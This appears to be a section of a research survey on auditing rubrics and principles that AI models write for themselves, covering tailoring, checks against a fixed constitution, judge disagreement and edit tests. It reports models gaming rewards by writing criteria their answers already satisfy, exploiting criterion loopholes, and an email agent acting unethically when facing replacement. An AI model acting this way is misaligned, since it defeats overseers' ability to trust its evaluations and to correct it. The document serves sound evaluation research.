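Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of the format. After reinforcement learning with the full reward, agreement between the model's answers and its own rubrics rose by 14.1 points, from an average of 59.5 to 73.6 on two tests of instruction following. The reward for meeting the reference rubrics produced a rise of 12.4 points by itself, so adding the reward for agreement contributed only 1.7 points, although Yu and colleagues credit it for the improvement.

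Higher agreement could mean that the rubric guides the answer, but rationalization would produce it too. For example, if a user asks whether to leave a job and start a business, a model that already leans towards encouragement can write that a good answer supports the user's plans, then encourage the user and score full marks. A model that leans towards caution could write the opposite principle and score just as well. Training reinforces the whole output, including the rubric, so the model can get a higher reward either by making its answers follow its criteria or by writing criteria that its answers would meet anyway. F penalises very short rubrics, but ten easy criteria earn the same reward as ten demanding ones.

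The team tested the rubrics by having another model use them to judge answers in RewardBench 2, a general test for judges. The table's middle column shows that judge's accuracy, and the last column shows the trained model's average score on three instruction-following tests.

| Training | Accuracy of a judge using the rubrics (%) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 71.7 | 53.2 |
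| + reward for agreement | 68.1 | 57.2 |
| + reward for meeting reference rubrics | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| + both rewards | 73.6 | 57.9 |

Rewarding agreement alone made the rubrics worse guides for judging other answers, as one would expect if the model had begun to write criteria that suited its own answers. Yet its answers also improved on outside tests that don't use its rubrics, so the agreement can't come entirely from tailored criteria. The model may be both tailoring criteria to its answers and using them to write better ones. To separate these effects, someone could change a criterion after the model has written its rubric and check whether the answer changes to match.

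The reference rubrics gave the model a standard it couldn't adjust. With that reward, its rubrics became better guides for judging, even though the reward didn't directly compare them with the reference rubrics. Yu and colleagues call the reference rubrics "golden", but a model wrote them for OpenRubrics knowing which answer was preferred. They are therefore independent of the model being trained but not free of post-hoc reasons, and the experiment doesn't show what criteria written by people would have added.

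### What a gap from human criteria can mean

*RubricBench* mentions a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which calls for rest breaks and accessible routes even though the user doesn't say so. Suppose people write those two criteria. A model's list might depart from theirs in four ways:

- **Omission:** the list has no criterion about rest breaks.
- **Irrelevance:** it requires the answer to name a particular map app.
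- **Legitimate difference:** it requires advice about carrying water, which the people would accept if someone suggested it.
- **Tailoring:** it requires at least eight landmarks, because the model was already inclined to write a long list of sights.

Omission and irrelevance are faults whatever caused them, and a reader can often recognise them from the request. Legitimate differences call for a second opinion, preferably from people who didn't write the original list. Tailoring is harder to find because it depends on where a criterion came from. The demand for eight landmarks might come from the answer the model would give, or it might be an irrelevant habit copied from travel guides. Tailoring can also cause an omission, if the model leaves out rest breaks because the tour it would write has none. If a tailored criterion matches a human one, comparing the two lists won't reveal the tailoring.

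None of these designs isolates tailoring. In the comparisons with human and expert criteria, the models wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone, so they couldn't tailor them to the answers under test, but they could still have tailored them to the answers they would have given. A model inclined to write the full SQL converter might well produce a checklist for one, but so might a model that failed to detect that the request was unrealistic. Researchers could distinguish these cases by steering the model towards a different answer, as Cox and colleagues did, and checking whether its criteria move further from the human list in the direction of that answer.

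## How to check generated principles against a fixed set

Comparisons such as *RubricBench* require people to write new criteria for every prompt. A developer can avoid that work by writing one reference set and comparing every generated principle with it. Using the same set for every prompt also makes it easier to spot conflicts between principles written for different prompts.

A limited search found no study that runs a full check of this kind on per-prompt principles, but researchers have published work on several of its parts.

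### The closest published check

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model write rubrics for single prompts and check them against a fixed "Model Spec". The spec has eight sections on safety, ethics and helpfulness, and is adapted partly from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, writes two related training prompts at a time, with a rubric, a successful answer and some failed answers for each. It then checks that the successful answer passes the rubric, that the failed ones fail it, and that the rubric is consistent with the Model Spec. Finally, the model answers both prompts afresh, and at least one of these answers must fail a criterion, which removes trivial tasks. If a pair doesn't pass these checks, the model revises it until it passes or the budget runs out.

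Of 7,480 attempts, 7,137 produced a pair for the training data. This rate is weak evidence that the rubrics were sound, because the same model wrote and checked them, and models tend to favour their own answers. The consistency check also tests only for contradictions, so a criterion passes if the Model Spec doesn't cover its subject.

In reinforcement learning, the team multiplied an answer's rubric score by its score for compliance with the Model Spec. Agentic Misalignment measures how often an AI agent that handles email acts unethically when it faces replacement. Training with both scores reduced that rate from 79.1% to 9.0%, while training with the rubrics alone was ineffective. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful requests. Its score fell from 22.6 to 14.9 with both scores and to 16.1 with the rubrics alone, but rose to 26.7 with the Model Spec alone. The generated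 rubrics and the Model Spec evidently contributed different things to training. These results don't show how many bad rubrics the consistency check caught.

### A fuller procedure

The procedure below adds a test for incompatible principles. Some steps follow published work and others are proposals. Nobody has tested the full procedure.

1. Write the reference set and fix its wording before anyone sees the test prompts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit them. Developers who write constitutions already do this. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people also revise a constitution whenever they meet a problem, with a model checking each change for conflicts. This keeps the constitution up to date, but a principle added because of a test prompt shouldn't count as a reference for that prompt.

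2. Match each generated principle to the reference set. It may follow from a reference, contradict one, or concern something that no reference covers. This step has published forms. The SIGMA check looks for contradictions, while *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) sorts model-written checklist items by how well a source rubric supports them, with separate categories for weak support and none.

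3. Pair similar prompts. Most pairs should differ only in an irrelevant feature, and some, as a control, in a relevant fact. Zhang and colleagues generate pairs of the latter kind for SIGMA, for example by changing whether someone has authorized an action, but pairs with an irrelevant difference are a proposal.

4. Exchange the principles within each pair and record whether both verdicts reverse, as they did for the employer and the union. This is a proposal. People should decide what each principle implies, because a judge like the one tested by Bagaria and colleagues would miss many conflicts.

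5. Have the model write principles twice for a single prompt, count how often the two give opposite verdicts, and subtract that rate from the rate between prompts. Researchers have measured how much rubric scores vary across repeated runs, but applying the subtraction to exchanged principles is a proposal.

6. Have people review the remaining reversals for a real difference between the prompts. This is also a proposal. If reviewers find a difference, they should state it as a principle and try it on further pairs.

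A principle that states its own condition should still give the right verdict after the exchange. Suppose an agent receives two requests to delete files, and the owner has approved only one of the requests. If the model writes "delete the files" for one request and "refuse to delete the files" for the other, exchanging the principles produces two wrong verdicts. If it writes "delete files only with the owner's approval" for both, both verdicts stay correct. The control pairs therefore also show whether the model includes the relevant fact in its principles or leaves the reader to guess it.

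### An invented example

Suppose experimenters prepare 400 pairs of similar prompts, and the exchange reverses both verdicts in 60 of them, or 15%. As a control, they randomly choose one prompt from each pair and have the model write a principle for it twice. The two principles give opposite verdicts in 25 of the 400 cases, or 6.25%. The exchange therefore exceeds the control by 35 pairs, or 8.75 percentage points.

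Another sample would give a somewhat different figure. If the two counts are independent, the excess has a margin of error of about 17 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4.5% and 13%. With 100 pairs and the same percentages, the margin would be almost as large as the excess.

The subtraction doesn't identify which reversals make up the excess, so the reviewers have to read all 60. Suppose they find a real difference behind 12 of them, such as one organization's members having agreed to searches. If all 12 belong to the excess, 23 pairs remain unexplained, or 5.75%. If the 12 are spread evenly over the 60 reversals, about seven belong to the excess and 28 pairs remain unexplained, or 7%. To narrow this range, the experimenters could repeat each of the 60 exchanges with newly written principles and see which reversals persist.

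If both principles follow from the reference set in 50 of the 60 reversed pairs, a developer who checked only for contradictions would find a problem in at most the other 10.

### Selective use of sound principles

If a reference set contains both a privacy principle and a confidentiality principle, the model can cite privacy against the employer and confidentiality in favour of the union without contradicting anything in the set, because the only fault is in how it chooses between the two.

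*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studies the freedom that people and models have when they compare answers under a fixed list of principles. It calls a comparison a consensus if all the relevant principles favour the same answer, a conflict if at least two favour different answers, and an indifference if no principle is decisive. In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. Two people who both value accuracy and reducing anxiety will prefer different replies if they rank those principles in opposite orders.

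In two datasets of human safety judgements, the list didn't settle a large share of the comparisons, either because its principles conflicted or because they favoured neither response. Buyl and colleagues also found that annotators often went against a consensus among the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such verdicts as misreading or ignoring the text, and argues that the principles people enforce can differ considerably from the ones they wrote down. But an annotator who goes against the list may also have a good reason that its writers left out.

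An auditor can check for selective use by recording which principle in the fixed set each generated principle follows from, then comparing the counts for different types of user. Suppose the model cites privacy for 80 of 100 employers and 30 of 100 unions that make the same kinds of request. Every generated principle matches one in the fixed set, but the 50-percentage-point gap is far too large to be chance. The reviewers would then have to decide whether a real difference, such as the employer's power to dismiss people, explains it.

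A developer could limit selective citation by ranking the references, or by requiring the model to name the strongest reference that competes with each principle it generates and explain why that reference doesn't take priority. Bai and colleagues' method prevented selective citation by picking a principle from the constitution at random, but that principle often had little to do with the prompt.

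### When readers disagree about the references

The matching step assumes that readers agree on what a reference means, but a fixed rule can produce changing verdicts. In the study of statutory interpretation mentioned earlier, He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a person come to harm. When a couple tried to leave during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

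One study measured disagreement by turning 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and having five open models judge whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure exceeded 85% for two rules, including one that required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

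Their measure of disagreement is entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of readers who give verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If ten readers split 5 to 5 over whether an answer complies,

D = −(0.5 · log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 · log₂ 0.5) = 1,

which is the maximum for two verdicts. If they split 9 to 1,

D = −(0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

The entropy is 0 when all readers agree. If one of ten readers disagrees with the rest, it rises almost halfway to its maximum, so a moderate value doesn't mean that readers are evenly divided.

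Much of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies at all. For example, an ordinary recipe neither supports nor denies anyone's right to equal treatment. One judge may pass it because it does nothing wrong, and another may fail it because it doesn't "clearly recognize" that right, even if both understand the right the same way. The separate category in the matching step for subjects that no reference covers should prevent some of this confusion.

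He et al. tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judges how to read a rule. They adapted 12 reading strategies from American law, such as keeping to the literal text or following the rule's purpose, and tested them on the five rules with the most disagreement. Judges without a strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

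Restricting the permitted strategies can increase entropy, although they also argue that in theory it can't. If nine readers pass an answer and one fails it, the entropy is 0.47. If the restriction excludes eight of the nine who passed it, the remaining two readers are split evenly and the entropy rises to 1. A developer who adopts a reading strategy therefore has to measure whether it helps with each rule.

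The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected or rewarded those that reduced disagreement. In this experiment, the readers were one judge model using each of the 12 strategies. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
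| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Some of this improvement probably comes from weakening the rule. The original required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A recipe obviously satisfies the revised rule, so the judges have no reason to disagree about it, but a history of torture that expresses no disapproval also satisfies it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. The researchers acknowledge, however, that revisions sometimes change a rule subtly and may not match what its writers intended.

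When a single model follows 12 instructions, its answers may also agree more than different readers' answers would. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* recommends using judges from different companies, arguing that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a constitution is clear.

For the matching step, several models and people should judge independently whether a principle follows from a reference. If they split 9 to 1, the auditor can reasonably accept the majority's view. An even split is a reason to clarify the reference rather than reject the principle. The auditor should also watch for a bias towards finding support. When a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite verdicts, all five models that He and colleagues tested tended towards the broad one. A model with this bias may judge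 that a principle follows from a reference when a stricter reader would not.

### How much a reference set covers

A clear reference set can still be of little use if its principles repeat one another or rarely apply to the prompts. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for auditing rubrics that apply to many prompts, and three of these measures suit a reference set.

Applicability is the average share of the criteria that apply to a prompt. Specificity is the applicability on prompts from the collection that the criteria came from, minus the applicability on prompts from another collection. A high value means that the criteria fit something distinctive about their own collection. The third measure, effective dimensionality, estimates how many independent things the criteria assess:

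E = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation in scores that lies along the i-th independent direction. It equals the i-th eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. If two criteria always rise and fall together, all the variation lies in one direction and E is 1. If their scores are unrelated and vary equally, E is 2. If 90% of the variation lies in one direction and 10% in the other, E is about 1.4.

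Roy and colleagues compared their method with several others, including Inverse Constitutional AI, AgentEval and Auto-Rubric. AgentEval derives criteria from a description of the task, and Auto-Rubric derives them from a small number of preferences. The table shows the three measures on UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared answers. The last column shows how accurately a judge predicted human preferences using each set of criteria, averaged over four datasets.

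| Source of the criteria | Applicability (%) | Specificity (points) | Independent directions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 82 | −6 | 3 of 4 | 68.2 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 63 | −5 | 4 of 4 | 67.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3 | +2 | 10 of 20 | 68.7 |
| PReMISE | 58 | +8 | 15 of 20 | 65.0 |
| PReMISE, after selection | 34 | +8 | 11 of 20 | 68.6 |

Before selection, PReMISE had the best balance of the three measures but the lowest accuracy. Roy and colleagues then dropped criteria that separated the answers without favouring the ones people preferred, such as criteria about length. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points, while applicability and the number of independent directions fell. The three measures describe what a set of criteria covers, so a set that scores well on them may still lead to wrong verdicts.

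Applicability, specificity and the number of independent directions remain useful for interpreting the results of a match. If each reference applied to 3% of prompts, a set of 20 would contain an average of 0.6 relevant references per prompt, so most generated principles would match nothing. If the set has few independent directions, a principle that follows from five references might have no more support than one that follows from a single reference. Low specificity isn't a flaw in a constitution, though, because its writers want it to apply everywhere.

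### Editing the answer to test a stated reason

A principle can match a reference and survive the exchange but still be a rationalization. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a stated reason affects a preference. (This is a different team from the He and colleagues who studied statutory interpretation.) The paper aims to explain the scores of reward models that return only a number. An explainer model compares two answers and proposes a reason for the difference in score, for example that the higher-scoring answer addresses the request more directly. An editing model then adds that quality to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

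The edits have to be small, or they might change the score for some other reason. A model first quotes the short passages that show the quality in question, and the researchers discard reasons that don't clearly distinguish the two answers. The editing model then works on those passages, with instructions to keep everything else the same as far as possible, including the length, the style and even the mistakes.

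The team tested three reasons for each of 300 pairs of answers, using two edits per reason. When GPT-4o proposed the reasons, 35% to 38% passed both tests, depending on the reward model. The team also trained the explainer on the results of earlier edits, and the best versions reached 41% to 48%. Even then, more than half of the reasons failed at least one test, although some failures may have come from poor editing. It would help to know how often irrelevant edits of the same size pass. If each irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests by chance.

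The same test would work on the judge that favours long answers and cites thoroughness. An experimenter could add the missing points to the rejected answer and cut other words to keep its length constant. If the verdict doesn't change, thoroughness probably wasn't the basis for it. Padding the answer without adding any points would then show whether length was the basis instead. RewardExplainer found that one reward model appeared to favour this kind of padding, along with more formal wording and more confident advice.

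These edits show whether the quality named in a principle affects the verdict, but not whether writing the principle does. A judge might favor thorough answers just as much without the principle, so the experimenter would also have to delete or reverse it.

### Criteria that hold across many cases

A developer can also test a generated principle on earlier cases. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, did something similar to describe the tastes of individual users. Their system, PARL, reads several texts that a user has written, such as product reviews, and proposes criteria that the user seems to follow. It keeps a criterion only if

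(past texts that satisfy it) / (all the past texts examined) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ can be as high as 1, so that a single exception removes the criterion.

On product reviews, PARL measured how often a text satisfied every criterion for its user. With the filter, users' own reviews did so 2.6 percentage points more often than reviews from the best competing imitation method, compared with 1.1 points without it. The filter seems to help, but in both cases the criteria only slightly distinguished users' reviews from the best imitations. The filter is also weaker than it looks, because PARL tests the criteria on the same texts it used to write them. A model can write criteria to fit texts it has seen, so new cases would provide a stricter test.

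High consistency can mean that a criterion is too broad to distinguish a user's writing from imitations. Qiu and colleagues trained one version of PARL only to write criteria that the users' own texts would satisfy. On product reviews, those texts passed every time, but so did at least 99.8% of the texts from each of seven imitation methods. After the team also rewarded criteria that the imitations failed, the users' reviews passed 93.1% of the time, while reviews by a model with no information about the user passed 27.2% of the time.

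A consistency filter can't reliably remove platitudes. Suppose there are ten independent past cases and τ is 1, so a criterion must hold in all ten to survive. A criterion that each text has a 70% chance of satisfying by accident survives about 3% of the time, while a platitude that each text has a 95% chance of satisfying survives about 60% of the time.

To adapt the method, a developer could collect past prompts for which people agreed on the better answer, and apply each generated principle to the prompts where it is relevant. The principle should usually favour the agreed answer. It should also rule out some of the answers people rejected, because otherwise a principle that every answer satisfies would pass. However, a principle that applies to only one or two past prompts would remain untested, and many useful per-prompt principles are probably that narrow.

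### How strictly to match

Everything above depends on how much support a principle needs before it counts as following from a reference. Suppose the reference set requires answers to be thorough and to suit the user's circumstances, and the model is given the request for a walking tour for elderly people. An auditor who reads the references strictly would discard a principle that requires rest breaks, because no reference mentions them. A looser reading would allow that principle, but it would also allow one that requires at least eight landmarks, since that is a way to be thorough. If the model wrote the landmark principle because it was already inclined to list many sights, the looser reading would fail to catch the tailoring.

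Strict matching is easiest when a model only has to rework existing criteria. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, GPT-4o converted source rubrics into checklists three times for each dataset, and few or no items lacked support in the source. A model that writes principles for new prompts is supposed to add something, so a low rate of unsupported principles could just mean it reworded the reference set.

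*Self-CTRL* (2026) instructs a judge to accept a stated principle only if it addresses the topic of the particular request and accurately describes how the model would respond. "Be accurate" would match almost any constitution, but it would fail here as too general. A principle that a model writes to justify the answer it already favours would still pass, because it would be specific and describe the answer well.

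Loose matching can also accept principles that fit the wording of a reference but defeat its purpose. Roy and colleagues had a model try to write answers that would score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. Another model judged that 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Human reviewers agreed with 73% of the exploits it identified, so the true rate may be lower. After the team rewrote the criteria to close the loopholes, the rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed. Generated principles might exploit loopholes in the same way, though the team didn't try to write any that did.

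The strictest option is to let the model use only criteria from the fixed set. This doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. On *RubricBench*'s difficult pairs, five judges averaged 80.6% accuracy with the shared bank of criteria from *Support Vector Rubrics*, compared with 57.3% with self-written criteria. But that bank is large, and a constitution with 16 broad principles might do much worse.

Developers could remove principles that clearly contradict a reference, accept those with clear support, and keep the rest provisionally until they have tried them on similar prompts and past cases. They could also limit the effect of a provisional principle, as Zhang and colleagues did in the SIGMA training by multiplying the rubric score by the score for the Model Spec. The spec score is an average over eight sections, so an answer that meets its whole rubric but violates one section still gets 0.875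 of the full reward. Zhang and colleagues were stricter when selecting examples for fine-tuning, using only answers that satisfied every section.

An auditor should report results under both a strict and a loose standard. If 60% of the principles have support on a strict reading and 90% on a loose one, then whether the 30% in between count as supported depends on the reader. Those principles most need human review, and they probably include the ones about rest breaks and the eight landmarks.
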